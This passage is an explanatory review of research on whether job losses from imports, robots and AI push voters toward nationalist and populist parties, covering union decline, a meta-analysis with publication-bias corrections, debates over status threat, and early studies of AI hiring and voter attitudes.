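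Kurer explains the difference by arguing that people who fear decline are drawn to identity politics, while people who have actually lost a routine job respond with economic demands. Such demands should favor the left, but the evidence that these people move to the left is weaker than the evidence that they move away from the right. Im and co-authors found more abstention than left-wing voting among the worst off. People also leave routine work for better jobs, and someone who has become a manager has different reasons to lose interest in the radical right than someone who is unemployed.

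If fear of losing a job changes votes more than actually losing one, then a firm that lays off a hundred people changes votes mainly by worrying thousands of others in similar jobs. But the effect would not necessarily keep growing as layoffs spread, because some of those worried workers would lose their own jobs and stop voting.

### The ordinary winners

Research on automation has concentrated on the people it harms. *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, by Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, studies the larger group who gained a little from it. These "ordinary winners" are skilled employees whose work became more valuable as computers spread. The paper combines a survey that follows the same British workers from year to year with data on how much each industry invested in computers, software and communications equipment.

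*Not so disruptive after all*, an earlier version of the study by Gallego and colleagues, found that digitalization had benefited a majority of the British labor force between 1997 and 2015, and highly skilled workers most of all. In the later study, workers who benefited became more likely to vote and to support the Conservatives and whichever party was in government. Gallego and colleagues conclude that these voters are a stabilizing force. According to Anelli and colleagues, a first draft from 2018 also found that workers who lost out leaned toward the anti-EU party UKIP, although the data were too limited to support a firm conclusion.

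The radical right can grow even when a large group of people is content. A small group that moves sharply toward a party with 5% of the vote can double its support, while a much larger group that moves slightly toward a party with 40% barely changes the result. If the winners of automation settle on mainstream parties and the losers leave them, the two groups grow further apart politically, even though most people are better off.

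The stabilizing effect lasts only as long as these people keep benefiting from new technology. Many of them are graduates who work in offices, and their occupations are among those most exposed to AI.

### How robots weakened the unions

The mainstream left lost votes among the people most exposed to robots, even though earlier surveys that Anelli and colleagues review show that workers at risk of automation want the government to do more to reduce inequality. This may be partly because left-wing parties had moved toward the center on economic policy, and because voters doubted after the financial crisis that governments could afford generous promises. Piero Stanig, one of the three researchers, told Dolan he suspected that the decline of labor unions also contributed.

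Unions used to tie factory workers to the mainstream left. They campaigned for its candidates, trained some of their members to become politicians, and encouraged workers to think about politics in terms of class instead of ethnicity or culture. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether robots had weakened unions in 15 western European countries between 2002 and 2018. Most of these countries publish no regional figures on union membership, so the researchers estimated them by combining survey data on how likely each type of worker was to belong to a union with census data on how many workers of each type lived in a region. They checked the results against official records in Norway and Finland.

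Regions with more robot exposure lost union members. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced the unionized share of workers by about a third of a standard deviation. This happened because jobs moved between industries. Robots spread fastest in industries with strong unions, such as carmaking, while employment grew in industries where unions have always struggled to recruit, such as logistics and personal care. Agnolin and colleagues found no clear sign that workers who stayed in robot-heavy industries were leaving their unions.

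They did not test whether the loss of union members then changed votes. They rely instead on other research, including a study by James Feigenbaum and co-authors (2018), which found that weaker unions reduced turnout and the Democratic share of the vote in the United States. European workers outside unions are also less likely to vote for parties that would serve their economic interests, but this is weaker evidence, because people who already lean left may be more likely to join a union. Union decline is therefore a plausible reason why displaced and threatened workers moved away from the left, but it does not explain why so many of them voted for nationalists rather than not voting.

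## How large the effect of economic shocks on populism is

Most of the studies of imports and robots found that economic shocks moved some voters toward nationalists. The overall size of the effect is hard to judge from them, because each measures its shock and its outcome differently, and because striking results are easier to publish than null ones. A *meta-analysis* deals with both problems by combining the results of many studies under fixed rules. *The Populist Backlash Against Globalization* (Scheiring, Serrano-Alarcón and colleagues, 2024) is the first meta-analysis of whether economic insecurity causes populism. It includes only studies whose designs could plausibly separate cause from coincidence, and takes 144 estimates from 36 of them.

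They define both populism and economic insecurity broadly. Populism here includes votes for the Nazis in the early 1930s, Brexit, Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil and American Republicans. Economic insecurity covers anything from Chinese imports to a sudden rise in the cost of foreign-currency mortgages.

### Counting the significant results

Of the 144 estimates, 96 were significantly positive, meaning that more insecurity led to more populism. Another 41 were not significant and 7 were significantly negative. If insecurity had no effect and researchers published everything, chance would produce about four significantly positive results.

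| Type of shock | Estimates | Positive | Not significant | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import competition | 47 | 28 | 17 | 2 | 60% |
| Labor market uncertainty | 42 | 24 | 13 | 5 | 57% |
| Austerity | 25 | 21 | 4 | 0 | 84% |
| Subjective hardship | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Automation | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 60% |
| Bank failure | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 60% |
| Foreign-currency debt | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
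| Less redistribution | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 60% |
| Housing demand | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Automation and imports have the same share of positive results, 60%, but the automation figure is based on five estimates from two studies, one by Anelli and colleagues and one by Frey and colleagues. If one of those estimates had come out differently, the share would have been 40% or 80%. The results for subjective hardship were all positive, but they come from a single survey experiment that measured attitudes, not votes.

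Austerity, meaning cuts to public spending and benefits, looks like a more reliable cause of populism than imports or automation, but the evidence for that ranking is fragile. When Scheiring and colleagues compared the types of shock while allowing for publication bias, austerity looked no more reliable than imports until they also controlled for research design. All 13 import studies use instrumental variables, while four of the five austerity studies mainly use other methods, so it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from austerity or from the method.

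Some estimates are negative because different groups reacted in opposite ways. In 2016, manufacturing layoffs among white Americans raised support for Trump, while layoffs among non-white Americans raised support for the Democrats. The direction also differs by type of populism. Import competition significantly raised right-wing populism in 22 of 31 estimates and left-wing populism in none of 7.

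### Putting the studies on one scale

A count treats a barely significant result and an overwhelming one alike. Scheiring and colleagues therefore converted every estimate into a *partial correlation coefficient*, which runs from −1 to 1:

> partial correlation = t ÷ √(t² + degrees of freedom)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error. The degrees of freedom are roughly the number of observations, and the researchers used that number minus one.

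Suppose two studies both find that a shock adds 2 percentage points to a party's vote share, with a standard error of 0.8, so the t-statistic is 2.5 in both. One study covers 401 districts and the other covers 10,001 individual voters.

- For the districts, the coefficient is 2.5 ÷ √(6.25 + 400) = 0.124.
- For the voters, it is 2.5 ÷ √(6.25 + 10,000) = 0.025.

One coefficient is five times the other even though the effect on the vote is the same. This is because the coefficient measures how closely the shock and the vote move together, and a single person's vote depends on many things besides the shock. The average coefficient across all 144 estimates was 0.058, which cannot be converted into percentage points or a share of the populist vote.

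Only the individual studies report effects on vote shares. Colantone and Stanig found that radical-right support was about 0.7 percentage points higher in European regions at the 75th percentile of exposure than in those at the 25th. Anelli and colleagues found a gap of 3.5 points between voters at the same two percentiles, and the gap was about 1 point in the two studies of American presidential votes. Publication bias makes these figures more likely to be too high than too low.

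### Correcting for results that nobody published

All 36 studies contain at least one significant positive result. Scheiring and colleagues also looked for unpublished papers, where null results are more common, and those all found an effect too. Such agreement is rare in social science and could mean that researchers never shared their null results.

To see how missing results distort an average, suppose the true partial correlation is 0.02. The invented district study has a standard error of about 0.05, so its estimate must be at least 0.098 to be significant. If only significant results get published, every published study of this size will overstate the true correlation about fivefold or more. The voter study has a standard error of 0.01, so an estimate of 0.0196 is enough, and a roughly correct result can be published.

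The *funnel test* looks for this pattern:

1. Plot each coefficient against its precision. If nothing is missing, the precise results bunch around the true value and the imprecise ones scatter evenly on both sides, in the shape of a funnel.
2. Fit a line relating the coefficients to their standard errors, giving precise results more weight. If less precise studies report larger effects, the line slopes.
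3. Follow the line to a standard error of zero. The value there is an estimate of what a perfectly precise study would find.

In these data the line slopes steeply, and the corrected value is 0.016. The simple average is much higher, at 0.058, because it counts a small study's inflated result as heavily as a large study's precise one. The size of the correction depends on the model. Scheiring and colleagues prefer 0.016, from a version that uses the square of the standard error, because a straight line can give a biased answer. The straight line gives 0.007, and a variant of it gives 0.005, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. These corrections remove roughly 70% to 90% of the simple average.

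It may also remove too much. The two hypothetical studies would make a funnel plot asymmetric because one used districts and the other used voters, even though they found the same effect and no results were hidden. The researchers checked whether the type of shock, region, academic discipline or research design affected the results, but not whether the data described people or places. A second kind of test, for an unusual number of results just above the significance threshold, produced mixed evidence. Publication bias has probably inflated the effects reported in this literature a good deal, but 0.016 is a rough figure.

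Correcting for missing results can make an apparent effect much smaller. Cools, Finseraas and Rogeberg combined 20 studies of whether a larger share of immigrants in a community raises votes for anti-immigration parties. The effect looked moderate until they corrected for missing results, after which it was negligible on average but varied a lot from place to place.

### Re-examining the European import study

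No newer meta-analysis of the economic evidence seems to have appeared, but two papers have re-examined Colantone and Stanig's influential study of Chinese imports in western Europe. *Import Shocks and Voting Behavior in Europe Revisited* (Backes and Müller, 2024) found no robust short-run effect on far-right votes, though far-left and populist parties gained. In the longer run, the effects persisted and helped populists generally and, to a lesser extent, the far right. The political fringes gained ground many years after Chinese imports had leveled off, a delay similar to the one in American House elections.

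*Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (Park 2026), the second paper, is an unfinished draft that the political scientist Peter Park's advisers posted in March 2026, after his death. Park reviewed 35 articles that use these designs and found that few of the recent ones test the assumptions behind them. He then rebuilt part of Colantone and Stanig's data, covering 2001 to 2007. Their instrument divides the growth in Chinese exports to the United States by the number of workers in the same industry in each European country. When a small country has very few workers in an industry, the resulting shock can be enormous for reasons unrelated to China. Park set the shocks for the smallest industries to zero and subtracted the usual level for each industry in each country and the average for each year, leaving only unusual changes.

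After Park's adjustment, the estimated effect on the average nationalism of the parties people voted for went from 0.32 (standard error 0.12) to −0.74 (standard error 2.5). The new estimate is not significant, but it is far too imprecise to show that there was no effect, since its margin of error includes the original result and effects more than ten times as large. China's sales to the United States also hardly predicted imports into European regions after the adjustment, so they no longer worked as an instrument. Park did not test radical-right votes with the new method, and he presented the exercise as a lesson in procedure, not a reversal of the original findings. Still, the exercise shows that the original result relies on differences between countries and industries that may have nothing to do with China.

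### Whether insecurity explains a third of populism's rise

Scheiring and colleagues also write that economic insecurity explains about a third of recent surges in populism. They based this figure on a pattern they noticed in calculations from several of the 36 studies, not on the meta-analysis itself, and it is not corrected for publication bias.

An invented example shows how researchers calculate such a fraction. A study finds that every extra 100 euros of Chinese imports per worker adds 2 percentage points to a populist party's vote share. Imports in the average region grew by 150 euros per worker, so the researcher attributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 points to them. Over the same years the party rose from 6% to 15% of the vote, so by this estimate imports account for 3 of the 9 points it gained, or a third.

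Each input can change the result. If the standard error of the coefficient is 0.8, the data are compatible with imports explaining anywhere from 7% to about 60% of the party's rise. If the party had started at 9% instead of 6%, the same 3 points would be half of its gain, even though voters reacted to imports in the same way.

Multiplying the coefficient by the average shock is the most doubtful step. The coefficient comes from comparing more exposed regions with less exposed ones, so it leaves out any reaction they all share. The multiplication is therefore right only if a region with no new imports would not have reacted at all. If voters there saw news of factories closing elsewhere and turned to the party, the estimate of a third is too low. If they enjoyed cheaper goods and stayed with the government, it is too high.

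Publication bias also doesn't shrink the fraction in any simple way. Stats and Society's *Does economic hardship really explain populism?*, a blog post on the meta-analysis, rightly warns that a fall of more than 70% in the partial correlation does not turn one third into one tenth. But the post also assumes that if economic factors explain a third, other factors must explain the remaining two thirds, which doesn't follow when causes depend on one another. For example, Scheiring and colleagues include Sebastian Doerr and co-authors' study of two German banks that failed in 1931. Both failures lowered local incomes by similar amounts, but Nazi votes rose only after the collapse of the bank that anti-Jewish propaganda had targeted. The whole of that increase could be attributed to either the lost income or the propaganda.

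### Tipping an election and explaining a party

The political scientist Yotam Margalit accepts that economic shocks change how people vote but thinks researchers draw exaggerated conclusions from this. In *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered* (2019), he argues that they confuse a factor's influence on who wins an election with its contribution to a party's total support. His column about the article, *Economic causes of populism*, calls these "outcome significance" and "explanatory significance."

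Margalit's main example is Brexit. Leave won by less than four percentage points, so a shock that moved a few percent of voters could have decided the referendum, but it wouldn't explain why nearly all of the 52% voted Leave. The same is true of Trump's victory in 2016. Autor and colleagues calculated that he would have lost three of the states he won if the import shock had been half as large. The smaller shock would have cut his margin in those states by only 1.7 to 2.2 points, and he won more than 47% of the vote in each. Margalit adds that in surveys of individual voters, economic insecurity accounts for only a small part of the difference between those who support populists and those who don't.

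Scheiring and colleagues reply that such surveys, taken at one moment, mostly capture a party's long-standing supporters and their stable attitudes, while studies that follow change over time capture the people who switch. Switchers may be a minority of the party's voters and still account for much of its growth. In the invented example, imports brought in 3 of the party's 15 points, which is a fifth of its support but a third of its rise.

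The reply works well for parties that grew from almost nothing, as many radical-right parties in Europe did. It works less well for the Republicans, whose share of the national vote was slightly lower in 2016 than in 2012, so there was no surge that imports or robots could explain a third of. Change in vote share is still the right measure for predicting the effect of a new shock, because the party already has its existing supporters. But how much the change matters depends on the party's starting share, since three extra points can put a party with 47% of the vote in power but would leave one with 6% in opposition.

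## Why lost work turns into nationalism: status, blame and identity

In the studies that Scheiring and colleagues combined, import competition usually helped right-wing populists and never significantly helped left-wing ones. This is surprising because people who lose income to imports or automation have an obvious reason to want higher benefits and higher taxes on those who gained, and left-wing parties usually offer both. The pattern is even more surprising for automation, because closing the border does not bring back work that a machine now does in the same country.

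Researchers have tried to explain why job losses lead to nationalism by studying the respect people lose along with good jobs, whom they blame, and which group they feel they belong to.

### Lost standing

A steady factory job used to bring respect as well as a wage. *The Politics of Social Status* (Gidron and Hall, 2017) argues that many men without degrees have lost both. Secure jobs became scarcer (in France, 95% of workers had permanent contracts in 1982 and 86% in 2012), and hard work came to earn less respect than skills. Over the same decades, women moved into paid work, and governments and employers put more emphasis on racial and gender equality. Status is relative, so people can feel they have lost it when another group rises, even if their own pay hasn't changed.

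This would help explain why people who lose out don't simply ask for money. Benefits replace income, but they may do little for a person's standing. National pride is available to anyone who belongs to the nation, so talk of national greatness may appeal most to people with few other sources of status. Psychologists have also found that people whose status is threatened become more hostile to outsiders.

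Gidron and Hall used surveys that ask people to place themselves on a ten-step social ladder. In 15 European countries in 2009, the predicted chance of voting for a right-wing populist party was about 6% for people medium-high on the ladder and about 11% for people medium-low, holding income, education, occupation and employment constant. In a 2013 survey of 21 countries, people lower on the ladder were also more likely to say that immigrants take jobs from the native-born and that their country should limit imports.

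Between about 1990 and 2014, men aged 30 to 65 without a college education also came to rank their own social status lower, relative to the national average, in ten of twelve rich democracies. (For the United States, Gidron and Hall counted only white respondents.) Women with the same education gained on these men, and by 2014 ranked themselves higher than the men did in five countries, including Germany and the United States.

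Gidron and Hall acknowledge that this evidence doesn't establish cause and effect. The surveys interviewed different people each time, so they can't show whether the men whose status fell were the ones who changed their vote. The influence could also run the other way, since a party may make its supporters feel less respected by telling them that elites despise them. Kurer has better evidence from surveys that followed the same people, who turned right while they still held jobs in shrinking occupations. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties* (2025) similarly describes far-right voters as people who often feel they have something to lose.

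### Hardship or status threat in 2016

Gidron and Hall treat losing good work as one way people lose status. The political scientist Diana Mutz (2018), in *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote*, instead tests hardship and status against each other as separate explanations. She used a survey of the same Americans in October 2012 and October 2016. If hardship won Donald Trump his votes, people whose finances worsened between those dates should have moved toward the Republican candidate.

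Mutz found that losing income, looking for work or feeling worse off did not predict a move toward Trump. People were more likely to move toward him if their views on trade, immigration and China had grown more distant from the Democratic candidate's, or if they had risen in *social dominance orientation*, a psychological measure of how much someone wants some groups to rank above others. Mutz interprets these changes as *status threat*, the fear among white Americans that they are losing their dominant position at home and that their country is losing its position in the world.

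She also used a separate 2016 survey to examine why people without degrees favored Trump. Differences in status threat explained nearly all of the gap in support for him between people with and without degrees, while differences in economic hardship explained little of it.

In *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018), the sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalyzed both sets of data. He mainly objects that Mutz counted opposition to free trade agreements, and the belief that China threatens American jobs, as signs of status threat. He counts them as material interests because Trump campaigned on both as matters of workers' economic security. The table gives his estimates of how much more likely white people without a degree were than those with one to choose Trump over Hillary Clinton.

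| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, religiosity and household income | 24.2 |
| The same, plus material interests (including trade and China) | 7.3 |
| The same, plus material interests, immigration and foreign policy | 1.0 |
| The same as the first row, plus status threat (without trade and China) | 0.6 |

Morgan calls this "probably a tie." That seems to overstate the case for material interests, which match status threat only when combined with views on immigration, isolationism and terrorism. Morgan says these views may reflect economic interests for some people and cultural values for others. Status threat closes the gap even after he removes trade and China from it.

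Morgan's criticism of the 2012–2016 data is more damaging. Only 51 voters in the sample switched parties, 25 from Barack Obama to Trump and 26 from Mitt Romney to Clinton. That is too few for the method Mutz said she had used, which looks only at changes within each person. Morgan also found that her computer code had run an ordinary model instead. He then analyzed how warmly people rated the candidates, which changed far more often. Measures he classed as material accounted for 8.5% of the variation in those changes, and status-threat measures for 3.5%.

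But most of that 8.5% comes from a single question, whether the nation's economy had improved, which accounts for 7.9% by itself. Mutz objects in *Response to Morgan* (2018) that people answer this question according to party, and that Republicans and Democrats revise their opinions of the economy almost overnight when the presidency changes hands. Her argument is the stronger one here. In Morgan's own model, changes in personal finances made no difference once he had allowed for views of the national economy. One personal measure did hold up, though. People who came to think that trade had hurt their own family became more favorable to the Republican candidate. In Mutz's larger model, this effect was about the same size but narrowly missed statistical significance.

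Mutz and Morgan still disagree about what it means when a voter opposes a trade deal. Mutz cites many studies in which people's views on trade depended much more on what they thought it did to the country, and on their feelings about foreigners and minorities, than on their own jobs. Morgan replies that voters who had noticed how far Trump's position on trade differed from Romney's are unlikely to have missed the economic reasons Trump gave for it. Fiorina (2024), a political scientist who commented on a draft of Morgan's article, writes that one researcher may treat a variable as cultural while another treats it as economic.

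Mutz's results are good evidence against the idea that recent personal hardship drove support for Trump, but they can't rule out a small effect of the older China shock on whole communities. She measured changes during an economic recovery, when most of the factory jobs had been gone for years. A man who lost a good job in 2005 and had been poor ever since would show no change. She did check local unemployment and manufacturing and found no sign that they helped Trump, but those figures describe a place at one moment, not what it had lost. The effect that Autor and colleagues found, about one percentage point between more and less exposed places, would amount to about eight of her 793 voters.

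### Blaming foreigners for what machines did

Workers at risk of automation tend to be more hostile to immigrants. In work from 2022, the political scientist Nicole Wu explains this as misplaced blame (reviewed in González-Rostani 2022, *Automation, Culture, and Vote Choice*). Using a large American survey from 2016, Wu found that people in occupations at higher risk were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration. This was also true of people such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers, whose jobs face little competition from imports. Servers may well compete with immigrants, so the trade result is stronger evidence of misplaced blame. When the same survey asked about the country's most important problem, 3 of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

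Foreigners are easier to blame than machines, partly because a plant that moves to Mexico leaves an empty building, while software takes over tasks gradually and out of sight. Tariffs and border walls are also simple to promise, and most people like technology. Economic nationalism gives voters a clear position on imports but not on robots, because robots may help their own country's industry compete. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) point out that a better safety net would help manufacturing workers whether they lost their jobs to trade or automation, yet even politicians who want more generous transfers also tend to call for a retreat from globalization.

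Correcting people's mistakes about why jobs disappear may not reduce the hostility. In three experiments by Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, telling people about automation did not reduce their opposition to globalization or increase their support for policies to prepare workers for automation, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the larger risk to jobs.

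A short text may be too weak to change a settled opinion, but many people also seem to know about the risk already. González-Rostani cites a 2017 survey in which about 72% of Europeans agreed that robots and artificial intelligence steal people's jobs. She doubts that ignorance is the problem and argues that people who expect work to become scarce have reason to see immigrants as competitors for the work that remains. She also describes an experiment by Armin Granulo and co-authors, which suggests that being replaced by a person hurts differently from being replaced by a robot. Participants preferred that a human take over other people's jobs but that a robot take over their own, perhaps because losing to a robot feels less like someone else doing better than you.

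*The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes* (Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc, 2025) compared automation with offshoring. It asked 3,500 Americans to imagine that a local company was laying off 1,000 employees for one of three randomly assigned reasons: it was moving production abroad, replacing workers with new technology, or going bankrupt. Agreement that political leaders should prevent such layoffs was 14 percentage points higher for offshoring than for bankruptcy, and 9 points higher for automation. So in the winter of 2021–22, before ChatGPT came out, people already saw automation as something politicians could act on.

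Offshoring also raised support for leaders with authoritarian traits by about 5%, while automation had no such effect. The measure is loose, since one of its three items describes a politician who does whatever it takes for local constituents "even if it upsets other people in the country," as many ordinary legislators do. In Europe, however, robots did raise radical-right voting. The most likely reason for the difference is that the researchers told participants what had caused the layoffs. Workers whose plant shrinks over a decade have to work out the cause themselves or hear it from someone else, who may be a politician who prefers to blame foreigners.

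Keeping immigrants out, as such a politician proposes, could lead to more job losses from automation. González-Rostani cites research showing that fewer workers lose their jobs to robots in American regions with plenty of cheap immigrant labor. If the cheap labor explains the difference, employers with fewer immigrants to hire would have more reason to automate.

### When culture displaces class

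Status and blame don't fully explain why people who need redistribution more might ask for less of it. The economists Giampaolo Bonomi, Nicola Gennaioli and Guido Tabellini present a model in which this can happen in *Identity, Beliefs, and Political Conflict* (2021). In the model, everyone belongs to an economic class and a cultural group but identifies with only one at a time.

1. People identify with whichever of their groups has the sharper conflict with its opponents.
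2. They then shift their own views toward the group's stereotype, meaning the opinions that most set it apart from the other side. They also exaggerate how extreme everyone else's views are.
3. A trade shock widens the disagreement over borders, partly because many of the people it hurts are already culturally conservative. The cultural divide can overtake the class divide.
4. People switch from a class identity to a cultural one. They adopt exaggerated views about borders and drop their exaggerated views about redistribution.

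Suppose half of a country's voters are poor and half are rich, and each class is evenly split between conservatives and progressives. The table shows what these voters would want, on a scale from 0 to 10, if they identified with no group.

| | Before the shock | After the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Redistribution: poor voters | 7 | 7.5 |
| Redistribution: rich voters | 3 | 3 |
| Closed borders: conservatives | 6 | 8 |
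| Closed borders: progressives | 4 | 3 |
| Gap between the classes | 4 | 4.5 |
| Gap between the cultural groups | 2 | 5 |

Identifying with a group moves a person's view on an issue by a quarter of the gap between the two sides. Before the shock, the class gap is wider, so a poor conservative identifies with the poor. This raises her demand for redistribution from 7 to 8 (7 + ¼ × 4). Her view on borders stays at 6 because the classes don't differ on it.

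The shock makes her poorer, which by itself raises her demand for redistribution. But the cultural gap is now wider than the class gap, so she identifies with conservatives. The cultural groups don't differ on redistribution, so her new identity doesn't raise her demand above 7.5. That is lower than before the shock, even though her need has grown. Her view on borders jumps to 8 + ¼ × 5 = 9.25. If the cultural gap had widened to 4 instead of 5, she would still have identified with the poor, and her demand for redistribution would have risen to about 8.6.

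The same shock can therefore push voters left or right depending on small differences in their circumstances. That fits the American House elections, where import competition helped conservative Republicans in majority-white counties and liberal Democrats in the others. This reasoning also suggests that automation alone should push people left, because robots widen the gap between classes and have nothing to do with national borders. Automation would lead to nationalism only if somebody connected the lost jobs to immigration or trade.

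Bonomi and co-authors report survey evidence broadly consistent with the model. But nobody can directly observe which group a person identifies with. The theory also allows demand for redistribution to rise or fall, so it is hard to refute unless researchers measure the two gaps beforehand.

### What the parties offered

How people vote also depends on what parties offer. Gidron and Hall note that the mainstream left's move toward the center on economic policy left many working-class voters feeling unrepresented. Populist right parties meanwhile moved left on economics and became more credible as providers of jobs and benefits. The choice some of their voters made may not be a puzzle, since they could vote for closed borders and social protection at the same time.

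This explanation works less well for the United States, where the parties had been moving apart for decades. The change there was in how voters saw the candidates on trade. In 2012, Mutz's respondents placed Obama, Romney and themselves at about the same point in the middle of the trade scale. In 2016, they placed the Democratic candidate more than twice as far from the average American as the Republican. Their own views had changed much less than their perceptions of the candidates. Mutz estimates that trade added almost 5 percentage points to the probability of voting for Trump, more than any other issue. Morgan faulted the model behind this estimate, but he accepts that voters thought the candidates' positions had changed.

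However, Trump's position on trade does not seem to have won him extra votes in the places that imports had hurt. Autor and colleagues estimate that those places had shifted toward the Republicans almost as much by 2008 as by 2016. Protectionism may have appealed to voters across the country, including many whom Chinese imports had not hurt.

Guglielmo Barone and Helena Kreuter (2021) found that competition from low-wage countries raised the vote for populist parties in Italian municipalities. The largest of these parties in 2013, the Five Star Movement, promised a guaranteed minimum income and won about a quarter of the vote in its first general election. In the United States, the conservative Republicans who gained from the same kind of shock in 2010 promised to cut public spending. The two countries differ in too many ways for this to be a clean test, but voters' demands alone seem unlikely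 to explain such opposite programs.

Another hint comes from a European study co-written by the political scientist Sophie Borwein. Irish respondents who saw automation as a collective threat were more likely to vote for the populist left, while those who saw it as a threat to themselves were not. *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?* (Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues, 2024) observes that parties have so far fought over technology less than over other economic shocks. Advances in AI, however, give them more reason to claim the issue.

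### Whether culture competes with the economic explanation

If lost work affects votes partly by changing cultural attitudes, people exposed to an economic shock should become more hostile to outsiders, and that hostility should account for some of their votes. If cultural attitudes are instead a rival explanation, economic shocks should not change them. González-Rostani tested this with surveys from 13 European countries between 2012 and 2016. People more exposed to automation were more hostile to immigrants and more nostalgic, and both attitudes accounted for part of the link between automation and radical-right voting. They also accounted for part of the link between automation and political disengagement, which could help to explain why some people who lose out don't vote.

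This kind of analysis assumes that nothing else shapes both the attitudes and the vote, which is doubtful when researchers measure both in the same interview. Voters may decide to support a party first and then adopt its view of immigrants. Results from Anelli and colleagues suggest a smaller role for culture, since controlling for class and values reduced the effect of robots on radical-right voting by only about a quarter. If culture transmits most of the effect, it must do so through attitudes those controls miss, such as feelings about immigrants or the nation.

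Women's rising status and more diverse populations would also have unsettled some voters even if no factory had closed. But economic and cultural change can reinforce each other. For example, women's move into paid work led employers to adopt equality policies, which raised women's standing further. *Countering right wing populism* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025) calls the choice between economic and cultural explanations problematic for this reason.

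For imports and robots, the evidence favors the view that culture shapes how economic shocks affect politics, over the view that culture explains the political changes instead. Rising furniture exports from China, an economic shock, changed votes in American furniture towns. Culture and the available parties seem to influence which way those votes shift, and the direction has differed between white and minority districts of the same country.

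## What AI has done to votes, opinion and parties so far

Unlike the studies of Chinese imports and robots, all the research on AI's political effects so far covers a period before any large job losses. Some studies compare places where firms hired people with AI skills, and the rest record what voters expect of AI and what politicians say about it. The US midterm elections of November 2026 add evidence from votes on data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on.

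### AI hiring and the 2024 presidential vote

Between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, American counties where employers advertised more AI jobs moved toward the Democrats relative to other counties. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, measured this hiring by searching millions of job advertisements for AI skills. Their formula resembles the one for Chinese imports:

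> AI hiring in a county = the sum, over all occupations, of (the rise in the share of the occupation's local vacancies that mention AI skills) × (the occupation's share of local employment around 2009)

Suppose software developers are 5% of a county's workers, the share of developer vacancies that mention AI skills rises by 2 percentage points, and nothing changes in other occupations. The county's score is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 points, or about one standard deviation. This amounts to roughly one more AI vacancy in every thousand.

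Across 2,715 counties, an increase of one standard deviation in AI hiring raised the Democratic share of the vote by 3.4 percentage points relative to other counties. Kamala Harris lost the election and most counties moved toward Donald Trump, so in many places with more AI hiring the Democrats may only have lost less ground.

Antoniades and colleagues think the Democratic gains had two causes. One is *economic voting*, in which people reward the party in power when the local economy does well. Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president when AI hiring took off. Democrats gained about 5 points in counties where Republicans had previously won more than 70% of the vote. In surveys, moderates in places with more AI hiring were less likely to be unemployed and more likely to approve of Biden. The other cause is a change in who lives where. AI jobs attract graduates, who lean Democratic, and the share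 of graduates rose with AI hiring in Democratic areas but not in Republican strongholds. Democrats gained about 2 points in their own strongholds.

Neither explanation would hold in a period of job losses. Economic voting doesn't always favor the same party. A Republican has been president since January 2025, so by the same reasoning AI hiring should now help Republicans and AI layoffs should hurt them. Graduates would also have less reason to move to a county where firms were replacing office workers, and some might leave. Antoniades and colleagues acknowledge that they observed only the early phase of adoption and that weak demand for labor could produce a backlash against whoever governs.

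The size of the effect is hard to believe, even for a hiring boom. One more AI vacancy per thousand could employ very few voters, yet the estimated effect of 3.4 points is more than three times the gap of about one point that Chinese imports or robots created between more and less exposed places. The estimates are also inconsistent with each other. If Democrats took 3.4 points from Republicans, their lead would grow by 6.8 points, but the Democratic margin of victory reportedly grew by about 0.5.

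AI vacancies may be more common in counties that were changing for other reasons, and the formula does little to rule this out. The import studies used national changes in each industry, but Antoniades and colleagues use each county's own vacancies, which local conditions can affect. If remote workers moved to a pleasant town after the pandemic, its firms might hire more AI specialists and its voters might become more Democratic without either change causing the other. The measure can also rise when firms stop advertising other jobs, so an increase does not always indicate prosperity.

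The result holds after controlling for imports, robots, the pandemic and union strength. There was no similar effect between 2016 and 2020, before most firms had adopted AI. That makes a long-running trend less likely to be the cause, but something else that changed after 2020 could still explain the result. The study is good evidence that AI hiring, unlike robots, had not helped the right by 2024, but weaker evidence that it helped the Democrats.

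### What people expect AI to do to jobs

Many voters were already worried about AI's effect on jobs while AI employment was still growing. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the weeks before the 2024 election. Among those who had not first read a political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 24% expected it to increase them. The survey also found that 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

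The people who held these opinions knew little about how AI works. The researchers offered them three descriptions of how a large language model works and paid for correct answers. Only 24% chose the correct description, that it works by prediction, which is fewer than random guessing would produce.

People worry much less about their own jobs. In a large Gallup panel of American workers, only about one in seven thought technology or AI was likely to eliminate their job within five years. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), using data up to the end of 2025, found that 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought this, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

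In the last quarter of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats used AI at work at least several times a week, compared with 22.5% of Republicans. But Democrats are more likely to have degrees, and controlling for education shrank the gap over the whole period from 4.8 points to a statistically insignificant 0.8. Among people of similar backgrounds in the same kinds of occupation and industry, Democrats used AI slightly less than Republicans.

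A revised version of the paper adds data from the first quarter of 2026. By then, a 4.2-point gap had opened between the parties in the share of people who feared losing their jobs. Bloom and Makridis had explained the partisan gap in AI use by education and occupation, but they could not explain this gap the same way. One quarter is too little to establish a trend, but a partisan division over AI would probably begin like this, with people's beliefs diverging by party before their experiences at work do.

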